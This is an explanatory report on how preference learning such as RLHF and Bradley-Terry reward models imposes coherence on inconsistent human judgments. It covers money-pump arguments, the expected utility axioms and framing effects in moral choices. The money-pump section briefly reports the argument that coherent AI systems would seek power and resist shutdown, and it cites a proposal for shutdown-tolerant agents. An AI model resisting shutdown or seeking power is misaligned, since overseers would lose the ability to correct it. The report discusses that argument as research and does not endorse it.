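# The costs of imposing coherence when AI learns values from inconsistent people

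## What is value learning, and what makes preferences coherent?

Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, ratings or judgments, so that an AI system can act on those values. The field exists because most human goals are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A programmer can try to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, but the robot may satisfy the definition and still ruin the egg. But most people can watch two attempts and tell which went better. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, fitted a numerical score to the answers, and trained the system to score highly. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

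Developers of language models adopted the method as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is now one of several stages in turning a raw text predictor into an assistant (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), and most tuning on preferences still relies on one statistical formula from the 1950s. Research on "value alignment" also relies heavily on preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject and found that 82 per cent let preferences stand in for values, 87 per cent used some form of utility maximization, and 79 per cent never defined values. They drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, three of them on learning from human feedback, so the figures probably overstate how uniform the wider field is.

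The usual methods presume something about the people who supply the comparisons, namely that one consistent ranking lies behind their answers.

### From a click to a trained system

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to tell their sister that her fiancé seems unkind. The chatbot drafts two replies, one frank and one tactful, and a paid rater clicks on the frank one.

When raters click on the reply they prefer, the click simplifies what they think. Raters work under instructions and time pressure, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating their choices as ground truth, since two reasonable people may disagree. About 40 contractors supplied the data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, and agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Some rating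 screens ask how much better the preferred reply is, on an eight-step scale, but Lambert notes that developers have reduced even these grades to a win or loss before training.

The InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine replies at a time instead of choosing between two, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. This saves labour, but a person who must put replies in a list cannot report that the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. The ranking format therefore removed any such cycles in a rater's opinions about those replies before training began.

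Next comes the reward model, a learned function that gives each reply one numerical score. Developers usually build it from a language model, altered so that its output for a prompt and a reply is a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these scores to the clicks. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two replies. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

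Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each option a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the raters' clicks likely. Suppose a rater clicked the frank reply, which currently scores 0.2, over the tactful one, which scores 0.7. The formula gives that click a 38 per cent chance. The loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that chance, is 0.97. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's parameters, which raises the frank reply's score and lowers the tactful one's. If the scores become 0.6 and 0.3, the chance rises to 57 per cent and the loss falls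 to 0.55. Because the same parameters produce the scores of all replies, one click also shifts the scores of replies that nobody has compared. This makes the method useful, because no one could rate everything a chatbot might write.

Finally, the system writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the system's starting point. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives an exact formula for the ideal result. Each reply's probability before training is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and the results are rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

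Suppose the frank and tactful replies start out equally likely, and the frank one scores higher by 1. With β at 1, the system gives the frank reply in 73 per cent of the cases where it gives one of the two, which matches the split among raters. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of the frank reply are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. The system then gives the frank reply practically every time, even though more than a quarter of raters' clicks went against it.

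Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the system directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. Raheja and Pochhi show that this method makes the same assumption, because it still uses the Bradley-Terry formula. A reply's score is implicit in how much training has changed the reply's probability.

### Why one score cannot represent a cycle

The example could include a third reply, a practical one that suggests how to raise the matter. The raters' preferences would form a cycle if most preferred the frank reply (A) to the tactful one (B) because honesty stands out in that comparison, the tactful reply to the practical one (C) because warmth stands out, and the practical reply to the frank one because it is more useful.

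Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance of preferring A to B exceeds one half exactly when r(A) > r(B). To represent the cycle, the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). This is impossible, because the first two inequalities imply r(A) > r(C). *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this three-option pattern as its example of what the formula cannot capture. Neither more data nor a larger network would help, because any scores a learner settles on must misrepresent at least one of the three majorities. How the misfit turns out on real data is a separate question.

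Variants of the Bradley-Terry model have the same problem. Some handle longer rankings, and others score helpfulness and safety separately and then add the scores. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) observes that these variants still rank options by a single number in the end, so they still rule out cycles.

The formula requires more than the absence of cycles. If raters choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C 73 per cent of the time, each lead is 1. A must then lead C by 2 and win 88 per cent of the time. If the raters chose A over C only 60 per cent of the time, their order would still be consistent, but they would violate the model.

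Cycles can appear in such data even when every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks the replies frank, tactful, practical; another ranks them tactful, practical, frank; and a third ranks them practical, frank, tactful. Each ranking is consistent, yet two out of three raters prefer frank to tactful, tactful to practical, and practical to frank. This is the Condorcet paradox, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) discusses as a hazard of pooling evaluators. A cycle in a company's dataset is therefore weak evidence that any one rater is inconsistent.

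### The four axioms

In this report, preferences are coherent when they satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory and do not change with how the options are described.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. This is easy to satisfy for tea and coffee, but harder for someone choosing between a job near an ailing parent and the job they have trained for all their life. They may have no preference and yet not be indifferent, because if they were indifferent, an extra fifty dollars a month for one job would decide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that the axiom's plausibility depends on what "preference" means. If it means whatever a person picks, completeness holds automatically because the person has to pick something, but if it means a judgment that one option is better, people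 can leave pairs unjudged. A rating screen with two buttons therefore yields complete data even from people who can't decide. Christiano and colleagues also let raters mark two clips as equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. They recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and left the pairs that raters couldn't compare out of the data.

*Transitivity* is the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. For example, someone who prefers an apple to a pear, and a pear to a plum, should prefer an apple to a plum. Cases are harder when each comparison draws attention to a different feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer who notices speed when comparing one pair of cars, safety when comparing another, and beauty when comparing the last. The philosopher Larry Temkin, among others, sees no reason why such a buyer's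 preferences should be transitive. John Broome answers that transitivity is part of what "better" means, so judgments about what is better must respect it.

The remaining axioms concern lotteries, which are options whose outcome depends on chance. *Independence* requires that a person who prefers B to A also prefers a chance of B to the same chance of A, if the outcomes are otherwise the same. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails". The economist Maurice Allais found a case in which many people violate this axiom. They can have $2,400 for certain, or draw from a hundred tickets of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, and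 many people choose the larger prize. Independence forbids this switch because both options changed in the same way. But people who switch can reply that the gamble puts a sure gain at risk only in the original choice.

*Continuity* requires that when B lies between a worse option A and a better option C, some lottery between A and C is as good as B. This means no outcome is so bad that every chance of it, however small, outweighs an improvement. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a small risk of death.

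In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that the person always ranks lotteries by expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. The preferences fix the utilities except for the zero point and the unit. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Utilities of 0, ¾ and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff represent these preferences, and so do 1, 4 and 5.

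The theorem does not show that anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, or that they should. The most common argument that they should relies on money pumps, series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent but leave it worse off by its own preferences. Lambert grants that the theorem in theory justifies compressing preferences into a reward function, but lists ways in which practice departs from the theory, including that measured preferences may not be transitive.

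A reward model's score also differs from a utility in this sense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measure how much better one outcome is for a person by the risks that person would take to get it. A Bradley-Terry model estimates the difference between two replies from how consistently raters choose one over the other. The estimated difference is therefore large when every rater marks a reply down for a misspelled word, and small when raters split almost evenly over a grave moral question. Reinforcement learning then averages these scores as though they measured how much better one reply is than another.

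### Same option, different words or different company

The axioms assume that we know when two options are the same. Coherence therefore also requires that preferences stay the same when only the description of the options changes, or only the rest of the menu, though formal statements often leave this requirement out. A shopper who will buy yoghurt labelled "95 per cent fat-free" but not the same yoghurt labelled "5 per cent fat" shows a framing effect. A diner who picks fish over steak, but switches to steak on learning that chicken is also available, shows menu dependence.

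Broome's position covers the menu case, in which a preference between two options changes with what else is available. The preference should stay the same unless the other options change what it is like to choose one of the two, in which case a full description of that option should include the change. This is sensible, but if any difference in context can count as a difference between options, one can redescribe every cycle of preferences until it disappears, and transitivity no longer rules anything out. The axioms don't determine which differences are real, so someone has to decide.

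Reward models meet the two halves of this requirement very differently. They satisfy independence of the menu by design, because the model computes a reply's score from only the prompt and that reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the formula's limitations, since raters may well be influenced by the alternatives they are shown. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, who doubt that preferences are the right target, find the same property in the broader family of models that treat human choice as utility maximization plus noise (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024).

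A reward model does not automatically score independently of wording, because it assigns a number to a string of words, and two strings with the same meaning can get different numbers. Its preferences can therefore be perfectly transitive over sentences and still reverse when the same facts are reworded. *reWordBench* (2025) adds training for consistency by automatically paraphrasing each reply and applying a penalty equal to the squared difference between the two scores. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) introduces a similar test for robots, which keeps the recording of a robot's behaviour fixed and rewords the goal, so that any spread in the scores comes from the words.

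### Judgments, learned model, behaviour

Discussions of whether an AI's values are "coherent" tend to conflate three things, any of which can be coherent when another is not. The first is a person's judgments, which may contain cycles, gaps and framing effects. The second is the model that a learner fits to those judgments. The third is how the AI system behaves after training.

A Bradley-Terry reward model is complete and transitive over the texts it scores because it ranks them by number, so its coherence is no evidence that the raters were coherent. The system's behaviour doesn't have to inherit that coherence either. In Raheja and Pochhi's formula, how often the system gives a reply depends on the reply's score and on how likely it was before training. If the tactful reply started out ten times as likely as the frank one, β is 1, and the frank reply scores 1 point higher, the system still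 gives the tactful reply between three and four times as often. The formula describes ideal training. Actual training falls short of that, and users type prompts that no rater saw.

Value learning methods can fit a coherent model to people's inconsistent judgments. The benefit is a single score that lets a learner compare any two options, extend scattered judgments to new cases, and give an optimizer something definite to maximize. The drawback depends on why the judgments were inconsistent. If a rater preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A by mistake, a score that breaks this cycle may be closer to what the rater values than the original choices were. But if the rater was responding to considerations that do not fit on one scale, the score contains a ranking the rater never held, and the system will act on it.

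## What do money-pump arguments show?

If every cycle in a person's preferences were a mistake, a learner that removed the cycles would only be correcting errors. Money-pump arguments are the best-known attempt to show that cycles are always irrational. They rely only on the person's own preferences, not on any view about what people ought to want.

### A cycle with prices

The first published example dates from 1955, and Gustafsson (2022) retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments* with a corrupt university dean. The dean has three contracts for a candidate: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the better title matters more to her than $500. But she prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the title.

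She starts with A. The dean hints that she could have C instead for $20, and she pays. He then offers B in exchange for C and another $20, and she pays again. Finally he offers A in exchange for B and a third $20, and she accepts. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can begin another round.

The argument assumes that someone who prefers one option to another will still prefer it if it comes with a small enough loss. The loss need not be money. Gustafsson writes A− for any option that is just like A except that it is certainly worse in one respect the person cares about. The candidate ends up with an A−, although she could have kept A.

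But this version only works on someone who doesn't look ahead. Suppose the candidate knows all three offers in advance and reasons backward from the last. At the third offer she would hold B, having paid $40, and she would pay $20 more to get A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A at a total cost of $60. She would refuse it, because she prefers to keep C at a cost of $20. The first offer is then a choice between keeping A and paying $20 for C, and she takes C. Nobody has exploited her, since she has paid for a contract she prefers to her original one.

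### A pump for people who look ahead

To catch someone who reasons in this way, which decision theorists call backward induction, the dean has to change the order of his offers. Gustafsson and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz devised a version in which the demand for money comes first. The candidate again holds A and knows everything that will happen:

1. She can pay $20 to keep A, and the dean will make no more offers.
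2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B at no charge, and the dealing ends.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C at no charge. If she refuses this too, she keeps A for nothing.

At the third offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less $20. Having A rather than B is worth more than $20 to her, so she pays. She knew she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. If small bonuses, such as a penny, would not change her preferences either, the dean can extend the series until she pays over $1,000,000.

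The order of the offers also avoids a technical objection to backward induction. Backward induction often involves predicting what a person would do after an irrational choice, and it's unclear why someone who had just chosen irrationally should trust themselves to choose rationally afterward. Here, every trade the reasoning recommends ends the dealing. Gustafsson shows that the candidate then only has to trust herself at points she could reach without choosing irrationally.

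She could keep A by resolving at the outset to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. But at the third offer she would have to turn down C while preferring it, all things considered, to A, and Gustafsson regards choosing against such a preference as irrational. If she instead changes her preferences so that she no longer prefers C to A, she has given up her cycle and so conceded the argument.

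She could also describe her options in more detail. Perhaps "A for $20, when I could have had it for nothing" is a worse option than "A for $20", and she ranks it below B. But unlimited redescription would make any cycle disappear, so Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. On this view, a missed chance to keep A is a sunk cost that nobody should care about for its own sake. This is a substantive claim about what people may care about, and many people do mind having been exploited, so the argument is less neutral than it first looks.

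The most obvious objection is that hardly anyone meets such a dean. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. He isn't arguing in the book that avoiding cycles is useful, or that cycles are likely to do harm. Writers on AI often want to make these further claims, since they use money pumps to predict what capable systems will be like.

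### Preferences with gaps

Preferences can also be incoherent because they have gaps, not just because they have cycles. Suppose a woman faces the earlier choice between a job near her ailing parent (A) and the job she has trained for (B), and even an extra $100 a month wouldn't settle it. She does prefer A to the same job at $50 a month less, which we can again call A−.

Suppose she has accepted A, and someone offers to swap it for B. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may well agree. Suppose they then offer to swap B for A−. She doesn't prefer B to A− either, so she may agree again. She would then have traded A for A−, even though she definitely prefers A.

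But she can just as reasonably keep B at the second offer, and then the exploiter gains nothing. Gustafsson accepts that this scheme is unreliable and builds a better one on a principle of caution. He argues that making both trades would be irrational. The second trade would not be the irrational one, since A is gone by then and she has no preference between the remaining options. The first must therefore be irrational, and whether it is rational can't depend on what she does later. So she should never make a choice that could leave her with a worse version of what she has unless it could also bring her something she prefers.

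Caution protects her from the two offers but harms her in a longer series of four. She again starts with A and knows all the offers in advance. The series ends if she accepts an offer, and if she refuses all four, she keeps A. The table lists the offers from last to first because she has to reason in that order.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses, she may get | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
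| Fourth | B less $50 | A | Either, as she can't rank them |
| Third | B | A, or B less $50 | Accepts, since refusing might bring a worse B and nothing she prefers to B |
| Second | A less $100 | B | Either, as she can't rank them |
| First | A less $50 | A less $100, or B | Accepts, since refusing might bring a worse A and nothing she prefers to A less $50 |

So she gives up $50 a month to keep a job she already had. This argument needs more assumptions than the one against cyclic preferences, including that what she has already turned down must not influence what she does next.

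### Are there coherence theorems?

Elliott Thornley disputes that assumption in *There are no coherence theorems*, which criticizes a common line of reasoning in AI safety. According to that reasoning, theorems prove that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies if it can't be described as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated when another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Proponents conclude that capable AI systems will maximize expected utility because they will avoid dominated strategies. Many writers go on to infer that these systems will seek power and resist being shut down.

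Thornley examined the theorems people cite for the opening claim and found that none proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the four axioms to expected utility but contains nothing about losses or exploitation. The same is true of two later theorems of this type, one by Leonard Savage and one by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. "Dutch book" arguments describe sure losses, but they concern a person's degrees of belief and place no constraint on preferences. The complete class theorem involves dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

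Money-pump arguments rest on assumptions that one can reject. Thornley proposes that an agent with incomplete preferences could follow a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it turned down earlier. If the woman swaps A for B, she has turned down A, so she won't then accept A−. She keeps B, which she does not consider worse than A.

The policy also protects her from the four offers in the table. By the fourth offer she has turned down B, so she won't take B less $50, and she keeps A. By the second offer she has turned down A less $50, so she won't take A less $100 either. If she refuses the first offer, she can therefore end up only with A or B, and she no longer has any reason to pay.

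Thornley argues that the policy can never force her to act against a preference, provided that her preferences are transitive where she has them and that she foresees the offers. The policy would force her only if it ruled out one of her two remaining options because she had turned down something better, and the other option was worse still. By transitivity, both would then be worse than what she had turned down. But she would have foreseen this and taken the better option when it was offered.

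Gustafsson discusses a similar rule, under which people stick to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it, and grants that it would block the argument for completeness if rationality required people to follow it. But Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in dropping the plan, since it is unclear why, once A is no longer available, it should matter that the agent could have had it. This is a fair question about what rationality requires, but it helps less in predicting what a capable agent will do, because such an agent can follow the policy even if rationality doesn't require it to. The policy protects the agent from loss and never makes it choose something it likes less.

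The policy makes her choices depend on her history. If she is offered B or A− with no earlier choice, she might take either, but after turning down A she always takes B. Someone who recorded only that last choice would wrongly conclude that she prefers B to A−.

The policy does not help people with cyclic preferences either. When the dean makes his third offer, the candidate has already turned down B, and she likes C less than B. The policy therefore rules out C, so she has to keep A even though she prefers C. The woman with two jobs loses nothing by following the policy, but the candidate has to act against a preference she still has.

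Money pumps are therefore a stronger argument against cycles than against gaps. This also matters for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all depend on completeness. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but can't rank A against C, violates transitivity without having a cycle. Gustafsson rules out this pattern only by first ruling out gaps.

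### What defenders of coherence reply

Some of the comments on *There are no coherence theorems* concern its title. One critic called the title "straightforwardly wrong" and added that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other ways of deriving sure losses. Another proved a small theorem. Suppose an agent can name, for any two states of the world, the sum it would pay to move from one to the other, and no round trip ever costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from state A to state B, and from B to C, it can't also be willing to pay to move from C back to A, because the payments would add up to a loss.

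The critic who proved this acknowledged that the proof assumes completeness, since an agent with a price for every move has no gaps in its preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cyclic preferences, so it doesn't show that the agent maximizes expected utility. By the end, the two sides agreed on most of the substance but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or only left an assumption unstated.

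John Wentworth once argued that incomplete preferences were harmless, using the example of an agent that won't swap anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. In *Why Not Subagents?* he retracts this and argues that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. He claims that an agent with such preferences could do better by its own standards if it committed in advance to a more complete set.

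Suppose a charity board has two members, one devoted to health and the other to education, and each can veto any project. One project would bring ten units of benefit to health and cost education one. Another would do the reverse. If the board votes on each project separately, both fail, although together they would have left each cause nine units better off. The board has missed a gain that both members wanted, even though nobody has exploited it. The members could avoid this by agreeing in advance to approve any project whose benefits are large enough compared with its costs. The board would then act as if it had an exchange rate between health and education, which is close to having complete preferences.

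Defenders of incomplete preferences answer that the board is only one model. A person may have gaps because they lack information or time to think, rather than because two parties inside them hold vetoes. Also, a board that could foresee both projects would approve them as a package, without any general rate of exchange. The pressure towards completeness is greatest when an agent faces many decisions that it can't foresee individually. A widely used AI system is in that position, so Wentworth's argument deserves weight. But it supports completeness on grounds of efficiency, and an agent might accept some inefficiency for the sake of something else. For example, *The shutdown problem* proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they don't resist being switched off.

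### What incoherence costs in practice

Economists have tried to measure how much ordinary people lose by being incoherent, using supermarket records. Suppose a shopper buys six jars of coffee and two boxes of cereal in a month when coffee costs $5 and cereal costs $4. In another month the prices are swapped, and she buys two jars and six boxes. Each basket costs her $38, and each time she could have bought the other basket for $34. Her choices imply that she prefers each basket to the other. A trader who bought each basket in the month when it was cheap, and sold it to her in the month when she wanted it, would make $8, or 10.5 per cent of the $76 she spent.

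Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011), calculated this percentage for 494 households in a Midwestern American city whose food shopping a marketing firm had tracked for two years. Of these, 396 households, about 80 per cent, were inconsistent at least once. The typical violation was small, about 6 per cent of food spending, or $12.80 on an average monthly bill of $213.

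Even this may exaggerate the inconsistency. Echenique and colleagues knew the shelf prices but not all the coupons that shoppers could have used, and price errors of that size could have produced the violations they saw. Their statistical test could not reject the hypothesis that every household was consistent, though they acknowledge that it rejects too rarely. They also call the exploiter in their calculation a fictional character, since no trader actually took $12.80 from anyone.

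In a comment on the paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues proved that the average Echenique and colleagues recommend is impractical to compute for large datasets. The amount that someone could extract also depends on the definition of rationality. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of money pump, which correspond to two notions of maximizing utility. Consistency is also a poor sign of careful shopping. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their budgets at random, only three or four in 494 violated the axiom.

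In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched published research for evidence that incoherence harms people. They found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive preferences, but none showed anyone being exploited repeatedly. They also found 200 publications on menu dependence, none of which showed actual harm. Across hundreds of studies of framing effects, the only sign of harm came from a few business school negotiation exercises, where the number of deals students reached could affect their grades.

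Researchers have found evidence of a pattern called preference reversal, in which people often choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the large one. Suppose someone prefers the safe ticket but values it at $3 and the risky ticket at $5. A trader can sell this person the risky ticket for $5, swap it for the safe one, and buy that back for $3. The person has then lost $2 and has no ticket.

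Out of 1,036 articles on the subject, Arkes and colleagues found four that tested whether people lose money in this way. People did at first, but most soon learned. In one experiment, a third of choices showed the reversal at the start, half as many did after three rounds of trading, and fewer than 5 per cent did after nine. In another, reversals fell from 55 to one after three trades. In a third, the average loss per reversal fell by 39 per cent, but reversals remained as frequent as before.

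Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions, only one of which survived an initial review. In that study, people placed bets that broke a basic rule of probability, but the stakes were imaginary. By contrast, in an experiment with more than 800 participants, those who chose inconsistently over time and violated expected utility theory earned more on average than those who chose consistently.

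This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because so few researchers looked for costs at all. Arkes and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence for costs does not show that there are none. The experiments with real trading show that incoherent people can lose money when someone sets out to exploit them, and that people adjust once they notice the losses. Gustafsson thinks this adjustment is no threat to the money-pump argument, because people who change their preferences to avoid the pump have learned its lesson. But the results count against the idea that incoherent people are constantly losing money in daily life.

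### Which preference should go?

Suppose the dean's candidate accepts that her cycle is irrational. She can break it by reversing any one of her three preferences. If she reverses her preference for C over A, her ranking becomes A, B, C. Reversing B over C gives C, A, B, and reversing A over B gives B, C, A. Each ranking protects her completely from the dean, and each puts a different contract first. The money pump gives her no reason to choose one ranking over another.

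Learning from losses doesn't always make people's preferences consistent. Arkes and colleagues review an experiment in which market experience eliminated the usual preference reversal but made the opposite reversal more common.

She has a reason to avoid the dean's trades, because she would rather have A than A less $60. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) observes that an agent in her position could conclude that losing money is good, since the loss is equivalent to a series of exchanges that are each good by her own preferences. This argument is not fully convincing. To conclude that A less $60 is better than A, she would have to link her other preferences in a chain, which relies on transitivity, and her preferences violate transitivity. But her reason to avoid the trades doesn't settle what she should think of the contracts.

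In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) treats coherence as an incentive that may or may not have an effect. Her example is a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to get morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. Grace argues that the assistant's actual preferences matter, even though one could always claim that it wanted exactly this sequence, since any behaviour maximizes some utility function. If the assistant wants its user to have both money and a good membership, but weighs the two differently from one decision to the next, it can gain by changing.

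AI Impacts lists four conditions for exploitability to change an agent without outside help. The agent has to be able to detect the inconsistency, the risk of loss has to be big enough to bother about, the prospect of loss has to motivate the agent to become more coherent, and the agent has to be able to alter its own preferences. Designers and competitors can also push an agent towards coherence. It is unclear how strong the pressure is, and Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not been enough to make humans coherent.

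Grace expects an agent that does reform its preferences to end up close to where it began. If it was indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it might settle on twelve. That guess is plausible, but eleven or fourteen would be just as coherent. In a footnote, Grace doubts that there is a well-defined right way for an agent to correct its own incoherent preferences.

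A value learner faces the same problem with less information. When it fits one score to a person's cyclic judgments, it has to override at least one of them, and the threat of money pumps is no reason to override one rather than another. Which ones it overrides will depend on other things, such as how often each comparison appears in the data.

### Holding a cycle without trading in one

A money pump exploits the trades an agent makes based on its own preferences. An AI can learn what a person prefers without adopting those preferences. Its model of the person can contain a cycle without being inconsistent, just as a football league's records can show that one team beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first.

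The danger comes when the AI acts, for example by negotiating with the dean on the candidate's behalf. If it consults only the preference relevant to the current offer, the dean can pump it as he pumped her, and she will be $60 poorer. But it could instead use a rule for choosing from the whole set of options. One such rule, which Gustafsson discusses, rejects an option only if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. In the candidate's cycle, this rule allows A, B and C. It rejects A less $20 because A beats both that option and B, the only option that A less $20 beats.

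The AI would have to apply the rule once, to the whole series of offers, and then keep to the result. Gustafsson shows that someone who applies it again after each trade can still end up paying for A, because A is no longer an option once they trade it away and nothing else rules out the inferior version. Gustafsson considers it irrational for a person to keep to a plan after coming to prefer something else. This objection is weaker against an AI acting for someone else, because the AI need not want C for itself when the third offer arrives.

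Money pumps are therefore a reason to be careful about how an AI acts on people's preferences, but they don't require it to replace those preferences with a single ranking. In the candidate's case, the rule still leaves three contracts, so the AI has to pick one or ask her. It can do either without first deciding which of her preferences was a mistake.

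## How much do wording and order change moral judgments?

People who rank options in a circle are vulnerable to money pumps. A simpler kind of incoherence can arise with only two options, when their wording changes. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was likely to kill 600 Americans, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

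The programmes are the same in both versions, because if 200 out of 600 people live, 400 die. But 72 per cent of the first group favoured the sure option, compared with only 22 per cent of the second. This is a framing effect if both groups took the numbers to mean the same thing, which some psychologists doubt. If a learner had only one group's answers, its conclusion about whether most people will gamble with lives would depend on which group it was.

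### The size of the effect

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a moral problem worded in terms of good outcomes, such as lives saved, with an equivalent version worded in terms of bad ones. In experiments where different people read each version, the average effect was d = 0.50.

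The statistic d is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread within a group. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, an effect of 0.50 is a shift of 0.8 points. On a question with only two possible answers, it is roughly the difference between 60 per cent of one group choosing an answer and 40 per cent of the other choosing it. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Tversky and Kahneman's famous experiment found an effect well above 1, so it is a poor guide to the size of effect in a typical experiment.

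Even 0.50 is probably too high. In the experiments that McDonald and colleagues collected, small samples tended to show larger effects than big ones, and suspiciously many results fell right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Journals may have rejected weak results, or researchers may have adjusted their analyses until they had something to publish. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this with trim and fill, a method that adds hypothetical missing studies until the small ones scatter evenly around the average. It added 93 studies, and the estimated effect fell to 0.22. For a question with two answers, that is roughly the difference between 55 and 45 per cent of people choosing a given answer.

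The corrected figure is a guess, since nobody knows whether those 93 studies exist. The experiments' results also varied much more than chance would explain, so neither average describes all of them. About 85 per cent of the effects came from the disease problem or close variants that changed the number of lives or replaced the disease with another catastrophe. Only 25 effects came from problems with no human lives at risk, and these averaged 0.43, against 0.51 for problems with lives at risk, a difference small enough to be chance. The pooled result is therefore good evidence about how wording affects choices between sure and risky rescues, but much weaker evidence about how it affects judgments of lying, fairness or loyalty.

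Still, framing effects are real. The Experimental Philosophy Blog contrasts them with priming, the supposed influence of things like a room's decor on people's judgments. Many researchers once saw both as signs that almost any small thing could change a judgment. Findings about priming have since failed to replicate, while framing effects have held up.

### How many people change their minds?

Tversky and Kahneman showed each person only one version of the problem, so they never observed anyone changing an answer. Subtracting 22 from 72 therefore doesn't show that the wording swayed half of the participants.

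Suppose 100 people answered both versions and, as before, 72 chose the sure option when they read about lives saved and 22 chose it when they read about deaths. If those 22 were all among the 72, then 22 people chose the sure option both times, 28 gambled both times, and 50 switched. If the 22 had all gambled in the first version, then 72 people switched in one direction, 22 switched in the other, and only six gave the same answer twice. The group results are therefore compatible with anything from 50 to 94 people switching.

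Averages on a scale have the same limitation. A shift of 0.8 points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that a fifth of the participants moved four points and the rest didn't move.

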